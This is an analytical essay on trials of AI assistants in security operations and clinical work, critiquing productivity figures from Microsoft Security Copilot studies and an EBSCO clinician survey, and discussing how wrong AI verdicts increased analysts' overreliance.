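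Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. However, they took 50.5 seconds per email, compared with 56.9 for analysts without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from emails that the analysts would skip.

In normal use, the product closes emails it judges harmless and leaves only the rest for analysts. Bono used the trial's results to estimate the effect of this filtering. About 12% of the original emails were malicious, and the agent had classified all of them correctly. Removing the harmless ones would therefore make malicious emails about eight times as common in the queue. Bono attributes 83% of the estimated 6.5-fold productivity gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. If the agent were less accurate and 20% of emails were malicious, the gain would fall to about threefold.

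Even the 6.5 figure is uncertain, because it depends on separate times for malicious and harmless emails that the paper's table lists as 2.8 and 1.8 seconds for analysts with the agent. Those times can't be right if the average for all emails was 50.5 seconds.

To test overreliance, Bono gave some emails a wrong verdict with a plausible explanation. The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent, including those who never saw its verdict. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

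| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86%* | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46%* | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. For emails the agent called harmless, sensitivity (d′) calculated from these averages is about 1.18 with the verdicts and 1.34 without them, and bias (c) is −0.49 with them and 0.28 without. The verdicts and explanations evidently made analysts more willing to call an email harmless, but no better at judging whether it was.

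Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with it. But they still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, and nobody will catch any if the product closes those emails without review. Suppose the agent clears 400 emails, of which 20 are malicious. Analysts who spent 50 seconds on each of the 400 would catch about 11, or one for roughly every half hour of work, and would wrongly flag about 53 harmless ones. That might be too much work for ordinary spam, but not for an attack that could shut down a company for a day.

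Microsoft's Security Copilot, which made novice analysts faster in an earlier trial, also helped IT administrators. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that administrators with the assistant were 34.5% more accurate and took 29.8% less time than those without it. The trial measured the effect of the whole assistant, so it can't show how much any attached evidence contributed.

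#### Results from live operations

Data from real security teams come closer to measuring total time. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared 89 adopters of Microsoft's assistant with similar organisations that hadn't adopted it. By the third month, adopters took 30% less time to resolve incidents. This measure includes the work between receiving an alert and closing the incident, not just the time the AI takes to write an answer.

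The researchers found no significant difference in the first two months. Teams may have needed time to learn the tool, but adopters may also have hired staff or changed their procedures. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish that the assistant caused the improvement, because it wasn't randomly assigned. Microsoft repeats the 30% figure in its marketing without this caveat.

Teams can also shorten resolution times by closing incidents too early. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) examines how often teams had to reopen incidents, which is a rough measure of the repair part of total time. Organisations that adopted the assistant reopened fewer incidents and classified alerts about possible data leaks faster, but this study also lacked random assignment. An incident that a team wrongly closed and never reopened would still count as a success.

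### Savings that users report

EBSCO (2026), which sells clinical reference tools, published a December 2025 survey of 1,000 American clinicians, in which 80% said they trusted guidance from evidence-based AI tools. EBSCO defines these as specialised tools that link to original research. Three-quarters of the clinicians said such tools saved them at least four minutes per patient, and nearly a quarter said at least ten, though these savings were self-reported rather than timed.

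These answers show that clinicians like the tools, but they don't measure how quickly clinicians make decisions or whether they reject bad advice. In the heart failure trial, nearly all the physicians expected the AI summaries to save them time, but the measured saving could have been due to chance.

EBSCO's figures are also hard to reconcile. In the same survey, 68% of clinicians said they spent three to six hours a week searching for and reviewing evidence by hand. A clinician who saw 20 patients a day and saved four minutes on each would save 6 hours and 40 minutes in a five-day week, which is more time than most of them said they spent on that work. Both answers could still be accurate if clinicians use the tools for only some patients, or if the tools also speed up other tasks. A clinic could measure the time saved by making the tool available on randomly chosen days and timing the work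 for each patient, including time spent later correcting mistakes.
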